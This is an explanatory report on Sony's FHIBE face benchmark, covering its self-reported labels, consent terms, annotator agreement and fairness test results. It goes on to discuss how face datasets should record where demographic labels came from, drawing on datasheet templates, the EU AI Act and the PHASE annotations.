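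## Sony's FHIBE: a face benchmark built on self-report

Sony AI, a research arm of Sony, built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) by paying people for photographs of themselves and asking them directly about their age, pronouns, ancestry and appearance. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Users may test software for bias with it but may not train software on it, except for tools that detect or reduce bias.

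### Recruitment, pay and consent

Sony considered ten data vendors, tested six and hired four, as Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*. The vendors recruited adults who could answer two of three multiple-choice questions in English. They excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four US states: California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. All four states have laws on biometric or personal data. More than a quarter of Americans live in these states, which include the two with the largest Latino populations, so FHIBE's American participants are unlikely to be representative of the country.

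Vendors had to pay participants at least the local minimum wage. Participants signed a consent form after learning that their pictures would be public and that strangers might misuse them, for example to make deepfakes. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. When someone withdraws, Sony removes their data, issues a new version and tells every user to delete the old one. It also replaces the withdrawn images, so audits that used different versions may cover slightly different people.

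### Who supplied each label

FHIBE separates lasting traits from those specific to one image. Participants described their lasting traits once and the others for each image. Vendors' quality reviewers could overrule some of these answers.

| Who supplied the label | Labels | Could a reviewer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The person, once | Ancestry, natural skin tone, natural eye colour, natural hair type and colour | No |
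| The person, for each image | Age, pronouns, nationality, country of residence, height, weight, disability, pregnancy | No |
| The person, for each image | Apparent skin tone, eye colour and hair, hairstyle, facial marks, pose | Yes |
| The person who submitted the image | Weather, lighting, scene, camera position | Yes |
| Annotators | Head pose, face box, 33 body and face points, outlines of body parts and clothing | Yes |

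Participants could submit photographs taken with devices released since 2011, and some images date from that year, so recording age and pronouns for each image matters. Someone who was 30 in an old picture and is 42 now should have both ages in the dataset, and someone who has changed pronouns can have different ones on different pictures.

FHIBE records both a person's natural skin tone and their tone in the picture, which also helps with the dispute over which of the two an audit should use. An auditor can group people by natural tone and then check whether the software fails on images in which they look darker. Participants answered both skin tone questions using the same six colour swatches, which Sony matched to Fitzpatrick types. Nobody measured their skin, so the accuracy of the natural tone label depends on how well people match themselves to a swatch.

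Sony's documents are not always consistent about the labels. Hutiri and Hoag's datasheet mentions gender identity and biological sex among the attributes that participants stated, but neither appears in the datasheet's list of labels or in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. The datasheet lists 296 annotators and 184 reviewers, while the supplement lists 333 and 79.

### Pronouns and ancestry instead of gender and race

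Participants could choose one or more pronouns from she/her/hers, he/him/his, they/them/theirs and ze/zir/zirs, or answer "none of the above" or "prefer not to say". Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns because publishing a person's gender identity or sex assigned at birth can put them at risk, whereas many people already share their pronouns. They respond to the objection that pronouns are not visible in a face by arguing that gender and sex are not reliably visible there either.

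FHIBE's pronoun labels do not let auditors tell trans men from other men, so auditors could not use the dataset to repeat Scheuerman's test of commercial software. The first version of Casual Conversations has the same limitation. The published comparisons also leave out people who use neither she nor he. FHIBE has 10,941 images when each is counted once per person in it, of which 5,037 are labeled she/her and 5,825 he/him. At least 79 have neither label, which is too few to compare.

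For ancestry, participants had to choose at least one of five world regions and could add any of 22 subregions. Xiang and colleagues rejected race and ethnicity as categories because countries define them differently and some, such as France, restrict collecting such data. They acknowledge that some people do not know their family history and that ancestry may not match appearance.

Ancestry also leaves some groups unclear. The American Indian in the invented photograph would choose "Northern America", but so might a White American whose family has lived there for 300 years. A Black American could reasonably choose Africa, the Americas or both. The 713 images labelled "Americas" therefore do not represent a group that people in the United States would recognise as a race.

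The audits count someone who chose only "Africa" as a member of all five African subregions, so a person with Nigerian ancestors who skipped the optional subregion question also counts as North African. Participants could type an unlisted answer for eyes, hair and nationality, but not for pronouns or ancestry.

### Checking what people said

To protect participants' privacy, Sony did not ask for identity documents, according to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025). The team kept a person's stated pronouns even when they did not seem to match the person's looks. Hutiri and Hoag say they take attributes such as age and pronouns "at face value" and that reviewers checked many of the self-reports only for systematic errors.

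Labels for apparent traits can vary considerably depending on who assigns them. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) gives a Jaccard coefficient above 0.75 as the usual standard for agreement. For a question with one answer, the coefficient is the share of images on which two labels match. The team compared the vendors' final labels with those of its own experts on 500 images. Hair type scored 0.81 for one vendor and 0.84 for the other, but apparent skin tone scored only 0.53 and 0.48. Those skin tone scores are close to the rate at which two of Krishnapriya's raters agreed on a Fitzpatrick type for police photographs.

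In a separate test, vendors labelled the same 70 images three times, and their pronoun labels agreed perfectly (1.00). This is weak evidence that the pronouns are right, because Sony sent out the images with their existing metadata, so the vendors probably returned the original answers.

Fraud is harder to detect. Payment gives people a reason to submit someone else's photograph. Sony searched the web for copies of the images, but Hutiri and Hoag warn that such searches miss some. Xiang and colleagues also removed images with "suspicious patterns" and chart the pronouns, skin colour, age and ancestry of the people in the removed images, so users can see whether the removals fell more heavily on some groups. This matters because Pew's screening of online polls removed genuine respondents too.

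Someone who fraudulently submitted a stranger's picture would have to guess the stranger's age, ancestry and pronouns from the face. The dataset would then contain labels perceived by a single untrained annotator but marked as self-reported.

The team also excluded images that lacked valid consent or contained visible logos or offensive content. In the remaining images, it painted out bystanders and removed details such as number plates and addresses.

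### Gaps in face verification

Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on eight tasks. One was face verification, which compares two images, as in NIST's tests. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that three models recognised when the threshold allowed one false match in 1,000.

| Group | People | FaceNet | ArcFace | CurricularFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She/her | 719 | 60% | 87% | 97% |
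| He/him | 795 | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| Darkest skin (type VI) | 412 | 83% | 98% | 99% |
| Lightest skin (type I) | 69 | 60% | 83% | 94% |
| African ancestry | 638 | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Asian ancestry | 689 | 76% | 92% | 94% |
| European ancestry | 126 | 86% | 93% | 97% |
| Oceanian ancestry | 11 | 58% | 72% | 75% |

All three models did worse on people who use she/her. Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* (2025) reports that tests with FHIBE pointed to greater variation in hairstyles as an overlooked factor behind some models' lower accuracy for this group. An auditor with only a gender label would have found the gap but not this possible cause. The gap also depends on the photographs. On IMDB-WIKI, an older collection of celebrity pictures, ArcFace recognised 66% of the pairs for both women and men.

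The models did worst on the lightest skin, the opposite of the pattern in Gender Shades. But that group has only 69 people, and the skin tone labels are unstable. The six skin tone groups in this test add up to 1,755 people, while the two pronoun groups add up to only 1,514, so many people must have had different apparent skin tones in different images. If the test paired only images with the same skin tone label, it left out pairs in which lighting had changed the person's apparent tone, which are probably harder to match.

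### Combining the labels

The strongest argument for collecting so many labels is that they can be combined. Xiang and colleagues measured disparity as 1 minus the ratio of the worst group's median score to the best group's, and found larger disparities when they grouped people by both skin tone and ancestry than by either alone. With RetinaFace, a face detection model, the disparity between people of African and Asian ancestry with type I skin was 0.11. An audit by skin tone alone, the kind that Casual Conversations supports, would have put these people in one group.

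This example is suggestive but weak, partly because the groups are small. FHIBE has 5,249 images of people with African ancestry and 533 images with type I skin. If 1% of the images of people with African ancestry had been labelled type I by mistake, those 52 images would be a tenth of all type I images, and could be most of the type I images of people with African ancestry. This mistake is easy to make because FHIBE numbers its swatches from dark to light, while the Fitzpatrick scale runs from light to dark.

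The team's disparity calculation also exaggerates some gaps. Each face's detection score is the share of ten overlap thresholds that the model's box passes, so it is always a multiple of 0.1. A group's median usually is too. MTCNN, an older face detector, had a disparity of 0.12 between people of African and Asian ancestry, which is what medians of 0.7 and 0.8 would give. The two groups' average scores were closer, at 0.64 and 0.71.

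The largest disparity for MTCNN, 0.38, was between two groups of people who use he/him pronouns: those aged 60 or over with type V skin and those aged 18 to 29 with type I skin. Comparing the best and worst of many groups makes large gaps likely even when the model performs equally well on all of them. If every group had the same true score and a standard error of 3 points, the best and worst of two groups would differ by about 3 points on average, and the best and worst of 50 by about 13.

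Labels describing the image itself help explain some gaps in model performance between groups. When models had to outline people, they scored highest on images from Angola and lowest on images from Morocco. Xiang and colleagues found that the Angolan images showed more of the body and were taken from closer up, and concluded that such differences in scores between countries may come from the photographs rather than from bias in the models.

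The team had seen a similar problem during collection. Vendors met their targets for skin tone, but at first only White people were pictured swimming or doing yoga, while others stood in front of plain backdrops. Swimmers were among the hardest people for models to outline. If some of that imbalance remained, it would lower the models' scores on lighter-skinned people, which were slightly lower for this task (0.93 for skin type I and 0.96 for type VI with one model).

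### Models that answer in words

The team also tested CLIP, which matches images with text, and BLIP-2, which answers questions about an image. For CLIP, they translated pronouns into descriptions, so the right answer for someone who uses he/him was a phrase such as "a photo of a male person". This treats pronouns as a stand-in for gender, although the team defends them as a different and less sensitive attribute.

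CLIP misgendered people based on hairstyle and presentation, according to *FHIBE* (2025), a post by a member of the Sony team. Xiang explains in Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing* that models tend to associate long hair with she/her and short hair with he/him. Annotator-perceived labels would have hidden this mistake wherever the annotators made it too.

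BLIP-2 answered "What crimes did this person commit?" for 19.2% of images and "What is this person convicted of?" for 36.3%. The team identified toxic answers using a list of keywords that includes "crime", "child" and "dead". Engadget reports that toxic answers were sometimes more common for people who have African or Asian ancestry, have darker skin or use he/him pronouns. Answers to a question about crimes are likely to contain these keywords, so the differences between groups are more informative than the overall rate.

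Sony's accounts differ on which model associated African ancestry with rural settings. Sony AI's post about the team says CLIP did, and that it made the same association for Asian ancestry, while *FHIBE* attributes the result for African ancestry to BLIP-2. The supplement lists rural and urban descriptions for testing CLIP, which supports the post but does not rule out a similar result for BLIP-2.

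### What self-report cost

Collecting the images cost about $308,500, or $30 each. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform added about $450,000, which brings the total to roughly $74 per image and $383 per person, not counting the work of 25 Sony staff. At $30 per image, a collection as large as FairFace would cost more than $3.2 million before any checks.

FHIBE is therefore small. Its 1,981 people form about 1.96 million pairs, and at the false match rate that NIST used in its tests by country of birth, software would wrongly match about 59 of them. That is far too few to compare false match rates across the 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry that Sony wanted to cover evenly.

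The coverage is also uneven. About 48% of the images show people with African ancestry and 40% people with Asian ancestry, but under 1% show people with Oceanian ancestry. People aged 18 to 29 account for 55%, and those aged 60 or over for 4%. Participants had to know English and work through an online vendor, which may have kept some older people out. Sony excluded children because it considered the privacy problems too great, as Xiang says in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025).

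The questions about disability and pregnancy were optional, and Sony publishes the answers only as totals, as it does for height, weight and country of residence. This protects participants, but nobody outside Sony can use FHIBE to test whether software fails more often on disabled people.

FHIBE also has no perceived labels for age, pronouns or ancestry. Annotators marked the positions of bodies and faces, and reviewers judged only visible traits such as hair and skin tone. Researchers therefore cannot repeat Feliciano's comparison of stated race with strangers' impressions. They can use FHIBE to show that CLIP misgenders a long-haired man, but not to find out whether most strangers would do the same. They would probably not be allowed to add the missing labels, because the terms of use forbid inferring participants' gender, race or ethnicity.

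## How a dataset should record where its labels came from

Sony published who supplied almost every label in FHIBE and who could change it, but most makers of face datasets have published far less. For *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) read the documentation of 92 image databases mentioned in research papers on facial analysis. In 34 they found no information about race or gender, and in 25 they found only summary figures, such as the share of women. The other 33 had a gender label for every image, and 15 of those also had race labels.

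The team checked whether the makers of these 33 databases had explained where their categories came from and how they were assigned. It set a low bar, counting any citation or claim of expertise as a source for the categories.

| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Databases that label every image | 15 | 33 |
| Gave a source for the categories | 3 | 2 |
| Described how the labels were assigned | 6 | 4 |

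Only Gender Shades and IBM's Diversity in Faces did both for race and gender. Many others described lighting, image quality and camera angles at length. Only one of the 25 databases with summary figures included a source for them. For the rest, Scheuerman and colleagues could only assume that the makers had either asked the people pictured or judged them by eye, so a user cannot tell a self-reported label from a perceived one.

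Fabris and colleagues surveyed 226 datasets used in fairness research, including many without faces. They found none whose creators had let people describe their race or gender in their own words. Creators rarely reported the accuracy of any software they used to assign labels, and very seldom reported how far annotators agreed. Face datasets usually came with only a minimal description of the labelling. For one dataset of 10,000 faces, it was little more than a statement that people had labelled the pictures.

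Fabris and colleagues distinguish information that nobody wrote down from information that exists but does not reach the people who need it. German Credit, the loan table that does not reveal an applicant's sex, has both problems. Its documentation was poor for decades, and many researchers have overlooked the 2019 report that corrected it. Racial Faces in the Wild may be another case. Khan and Fu treated its labels as annotators' judgements, but Fabris and colleagues list it among the datasets labelled by commercial software. Some of the conflict that Khan and Fu measured between datasets may therefore have been between annotators' judgements and a program's output.

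### How a label's source can reverse a verdict

In *False Confidence* (2026), Juni, Feragen and Parikh tested whether software that outlines neck bones and discs in MRI scans worked equally well across sex, age and race. The labels in question were the reference outlines used to score the software. The patients' demographic labels stayed the same throughout.

In the public dataset the team used, a radiologist reviewed and corrected the outlines for about 40% of the scans. A program trained on those expert outlines produced the rest. To isolate the effect of the outlines' source, the team had a second model outline 76 of the expert-outlined scans, none of which it had seen before. They then scored the same output from the software under test against both sets of outlines.

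| | Expert outlines | Machine outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap with the reference (1 is perfect) | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Standard deviation within age groups | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Gap between best and worst age group | 2.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Statistically significant results, out of 63 tests | 0 | 11 |

All 11 significant results were comparisons by age. The gap between age groups was smaller with the machine outlines, but the scores also varied much less, so the tests detected it. The software under test and the model that made the reference outlines were trained partly on the same expert outlines, so they made similar mistakes, and their outlines matched each other more closely than either set matched the experts'. An auditor with only the machine outlines would have overrated the software and reported an age disparity that the expert outlines did not support.

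Machine labels can also exaggerate a gap between groups. Juni and colleagues cite earlier work on breast MRI in which the ratio between two groups' success rates fell from 0.87 to 0.82 when machine labels replaced expert ones. Their own evidence comes from only one hospital system and 76 scans, about 20 of them from Black patients. The team had to make the machine outlines itself because no scan in the dataset has both expert and machine outlines.

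The result does not carry over directly to most face audits, which use demographic labels to group people, not to check whether the software was right. It does apply to tests of software that predicts gender, age or race, where the label is also the correct answer. If a model trained on FairFace labels a new set of faces, another model trained on FairFace will score well on them because both learned the habits of FairFace's annotators. A user can discount that score only if the documentation names the model that assigned the labels and the data it was trained on.

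### What the templates cover

The best-known template is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* and modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. Its more than fifty questions include whether the data were directly observable, reported by the subjects or inferred from other data, and whether anyone checked them. They also cover how the dataset's makers identified subgroups and whether they kept the raw data.

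A perceived label does not fit any of the three options well. The datasheet's examples of inferred data are guesses by a model, so a dataset maker who believes that race is visible in a face could honestly answer "directly observable". The datasheet also has no questions about the wording shown to annotators, the answers they could choose from or how often they agreed.

Gebru and colleagues left this gap in the example datasheet they filled in for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 news photographs. After the set was created, other researchers paid three crowd workers per image to label age, perceived gender and race. The datasheet lists the race results as 83.5% White, 8.47% Black and 8.03% Asian. These add up to 100%, but the datasheet does not record whether workers had any other option, or how the researchers combined three answers into one. Its answer to the question about sensitive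 data, such as racial origin, is that the information came from news stories and is not confidential, although the race labels came from the crowd workers.

Google's Data Cards are a shorter format, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as documentation for teams. The published template has entries for the source of each sensitive attribute, the method of collecting it, and the annotators. These entries come closer to recording where labels came from, but a dataset's maker can write "human annotation" as the method and leave out the question annotators were asked and the options they were given.

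*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) deals with paid annotation in much more detail. Its questions cover:

- the precise instructions that annotators received
- whether the makers selected annotators by demographic characteristics
- patterns of disagreement and their possible causes
- how individual answers relate to the published label
- pay, and whether annotators can later withdraw their data.

Sony completed one of these for FHIBE. The template covers annotators, so it has no questions about how the people pictured described themselves or how many declined to. A dataset with both self-reported and annotator-perceived labels therefore needs additional documentation.

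Croissant, a metadata format from the industry group MLCommons, describes a dataset in a form that software can read. Its responsible-AI extension has fields for the annotation protocol, the number of annotations per item, the annotators' demographics and any machine annotation tools. A download site could use them to flag face datasets that leave the annotation fields empty. But the fields describe the dataset as a whole, so a maker who collected ages from participants and race from annotators has to explain both in the same field. Gebru and colleagues did not want datasheets to be produced automatically, because writing one makes the creators reflect on their choices, but this objection doesn't apply to Croissant if a person fills in the fields.

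The clearest rule about self-report comes from medicine. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) makes 29 recommendations, agreed through several rounds of voting, the first with 194 participants. It recommends that attributes that people assign be self-reported wherever possible. If someone else or a computer supplied them, the documentation should explain how and why. The documentation should also give the proportion recorded as "unknown", "other" and "prefer not to say", and where possible include the original answers alongside any that the dataset's makers recoded. The recommendation on attributes does not mention agreement between observers. Such agreement matters more for photographs from the web than in a hospital, where staff can ask the patient.

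### What the law and the testing standard require

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. These include systems that identify people remotely from their faces, sort them by sensitive characteristics or recognise their emotions, but not those that only confirm a claimed identity. Providers must have suitable practices covering the data's origin, preparation such as annotation and labelling, and their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. An annex on technical documentation mentions datasheets covering the data's provenance and the labelling procedures.

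The act does not say that documentation must distinguish self-reported from perceived labels, so a provider could meet these terms in several ways. The duty to state assumptions comes closest to requiring this distinction. A provider who treats annotators' guesses as people's race is assuming that the guesses are correct, and ought to say so in the documentation.

Article 10 also allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as race or ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The provider must control and document access, must not pass the data to others, and must delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The labels will therefore often no longer exist when someone questions the audit. The provider can keep a record of the question, the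 options and the agreement between raters if it gives only totals, because it then contains no personal data.

The act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. It also proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data to other AI systems. Providers should check the dates and terms in the current consolidated text rather than the 2024 version.

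ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard published in 2024, covers how to measure differences in biometric performance between demographic groups. It includes guidance on determining which group a person belongs to. The standard applies to biometric recognition, not to software that estimates age or gender. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

### A provenance record for each label

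None of these documents contains everything a user needs to interpret a demographic label. The record below draws on their questions and on the problems in the cases so far. Each label gets its own column, even when two labels describe the same attribute. The example dataset is invented and has one studio portrait each of 2,000 adults.

| Field | Self-reported race | Perceived race |
|---|---|---|
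| Attribute | Race, as people classify themselves | Race, as strangers judge it from a face |
| Source | Self-reported | Perceived |
| Exact question | "Which of these describe you? Tick all that apply." | "Which of these would you guess describe this person? Tick all that apply." |
| Options | American Indian, Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern, Pacific Islander, White, another (write in), prefer not to say | The same, with "cannot tell" in place of "prefer not to say" |
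| Who answered | The person pictured, on a paper form | 50 paid online workers |
| What they saw | Nothing; answered before the photograph | The portrait, cropped to the face |
| Raters per person | 1 | 5 |
| Raters' backgrounds | Not applicable | Age band, gender, race and country, published as totals |
| Aggregation rule | None; every ticked box is kept | A box counts if at least three raters ticked it; otherwise "no consensus" |
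| Agreement | 188 of 200 people gave the same answer four weeks later | Fleiss' kappa: Black 0.85, White 0.70, Latino 0.42, American Indian 0.10 |
| Raw votes kept | Yes, including written answers | Yes, all five per portrait |
| Refusals | 60 people preferred not to say | 400 of 10,000 answers were "cannot tell"; 170 portraits had no consensus |
| Date | March 2026 | June 2026 |
| Consent and permitted use | Testing for bias only; people can withdraw | Subjects agreed to labelling by strangers; raters agreed to release of their votes |

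The two questions offer the same races and both allow several answers, unlike the forms in Feliciano's dating-site study.

An auditor can use the kappa for each category to judge for which groups the perceived label is reliable enough to use. Raters hardly agreed on who looks American Indian (kappa 0.10), so an error rate for that perceived group would mean very little. The auditor could still use the self-reported label for American Indians if enough of them took part.

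Suppose the person in the invented photograph took part, ticked American Indian, and received four votes for White and one for Latino. The consensus label is White. A user who has only that label must accept the makers' rule, but one who also has the raw votes can apply a stricter rule or compare portraits with four matching votes to those with three. The team behind MORPH also reduced conflicting labels to one when they found 33 people whose recorded race differed between pictures. According to Scheuerman and colleagues, they settled some cases by taking the race that appeared on at least half of a person's pictures and others by looking at the faces, and set the rest to "Other". The first rule could not settle an even split between two races, because each would appear on half of the pictures.

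Refusals need their own field because a blank or an "unknown" can mean several things, as it can in NIST's mugshot data. The date of a label matters because people's answers change, as those of many Brazilian candidates did between elections. If a photograph is older than its label, the record should give both dates.

For an administrative label, the "who answered" field should identify whoever first made the entry. For a machine-inferred label, it should give the model and version, the source of the model's training labels, whether those labels were perceived, and any confidence cut-off.

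The data file should also show the source of the labels, for example through column names such as `race_self_reported` and `race_perceived`, so that users who never open the documentation will still see it.

### PHASE: publishing every vote

The name of one dataset already marks its labels as perceived, much as the perceived column of this record would. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), Garcia, Hirota and colleagues labelled people in 18,889 pictures from Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with captions. They named the labels PHASE, short for Perceived Human Annotations for Social Evaluation.

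Software located the people in each picture, and the team removed regions that showed nobody, several people or something other than a photograph. Three Mechanical Turk workers then labelled each of the remaining 35,347 regions. They saw only the cropped person when judging age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity, so that the surroundings would not influence them, and the whole picture when judging emotion and activity. They could answer "unsure" for any attribute.

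Garcia and colleagues published both the individual answers and a majority label, which is "disagreement" when all three workers differed. The table shows how often the workers agreed on the larger part of the dataset. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Attribute | Fleiss' kappa | All three agreed | At least two agreed | Majority labels that rest on two votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
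| Gender | 0.89 | 92.5% | 99.6% | 7% |
| Age, five groups | 0.44 | 48.8% | 97.2% | 50% |
| Ethnicity, eight groups | 0.41 | 50.9% | 90.1% | 44% |
| Skin tone, six types | 0.24 | 27.1% | 86.3% | 69% |

If the team had published only the majority labels, 90% of the regions would have an ethnicity label, and users could not tell that a third worker had disagreed about almost half of them. Because the team also published the disagreements, a user can repeat an analysis on the unanimously labeled faces alone to see how much a result depends on the disputed ones.

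The team also surveyed the 84 workers and published the anonymised answers. About 74% were from the United States and 20% from India, and 14% reported one of the three darker skin types. Garcia and colleagues suggest that the workers' similar backgrounds may explain their level of agreement on ethnicity. The survey covered age, gender, nationality and skin tone but not the workers' own ethnicity, so nobody can use it to test whether workers saw their own group differently.

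### Privacy

A face can identify someone even if the dataset contains no names. Fabris and colleagues consider face recognition datasets especially easy to link back to individuals, and a race or gender label published beside the picture then becomes public information about that person. But most fields in the provenance record describe the labeling procedure, so the makers can publish the question, the options, the aggregation rule and the agreement scores even if they keep the labels private or release them only on request.

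Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing attributes only as totals when individual labels could endanger someone. Very small totals can still identify people. If a dataset reports that one participant from a named town is non-binary, the neighbours may know who it is. Dataset makers can merge the smallest categories to reduce this risk, but they should say so, because merging removes the groups that an auditor may most want to examine.

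People can also consent to each label separately. Fabris and colleagues praise a recent consent form from the Framingham Heart Study in the US, which has separate boxes for taking part, use of the data, genetic research, sharing with outsiders and being told of findings. A face dataset could let people agree to an age label but refuse one for race, or allow their data to be used to test for bias but not to train software. Makers can also restrict the use of some people's images. The licence of the Iranian Face Database, for example, forbids publishing its pictures of women.

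Publishing raw votes with annotators' backgrounds puts their privacy at risk. Only one of the 84 PHASE workers was from Brazil and only one from China, so anyone who knew that either had taken part could find that person's row in the survey. CrowdWorkSheets warns developers about making annotators identifiable in this way. Broad categories, such as continent in place of country, reduce the risk but make it harder to study how annotators' backgrounds affect their labels. Scheuerman and colleagues want dataset makers to document who the annotators were without forcing anyone to disclose a marginalised identity.

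### Cost and old datasets

Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that documentation always takes time, and that a datasheet may expose an organisation to legal risk. When they tested their questions with product teams at two large US technology companies, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so the researchers spread these questions across the other sections. The teams' avoidance is a good reason to keep consent and refusals in the same table as the label they concern.

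Keeping this record takes little extra work if makers fill it in while they collect the labels, because they already have the question, the options and the votes. All the individual answers in PHASE, three for each of six attributes, come to about 636,000 entries, which is a modest file. Interviewing participants again or using five raters instead of three costs money, but a maker who cannot afford that can write "one rater, agreement not measured", which still helps people decide how far to trust the label.

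Reconstructing the record later takes much more work. Fabris and colleagues wrote short descriptions of all 226 datasets, contacting the creators and other experts and receiving comments from 79 people. They produced full datasheets only for the three most popular datasets.

For some old datasets, nobody can recover the source of the labels, because the makers have moved on or never knew it. Neither MORPH nor MEDS, for example, records who first assigned each person's race. The right entry is then "unknown", with a note of who was asked and which files were searched. Alderman and colleagues also recommend stating that information is unavailable. Guessing "self-reported" because the data came from an official form would be worse than leaving the field empty, since an auditor would have no reason to doubt the guess.

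Researchers can also relabel old pictures, as they did for Labeled Faces in the Wild. This gives the dataset perceived labels with a known source, but it cannot recover how the people pictured would have described themselves. The new labels should go in a new column beside the old ones, so that users can compare results from earlier papers.

Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that makers revise or withdraw databases they cannot defend, but copies remain after a database is withdrawn. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, its large collection of celebrity faces, after critics found that it included people who were not celebrities and had not agreed to take part. Fabris and colleagues note that it still circulates on file-sharing networks. Racial Faces in the Wild and BUPT Faces, which both have race labels, contain pictures from it. Their records should name both the source of the images, MS-Celeb-1M,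 and the software that assigned race, because a user who sees only the derived dataset cannot otherwise find out about either.
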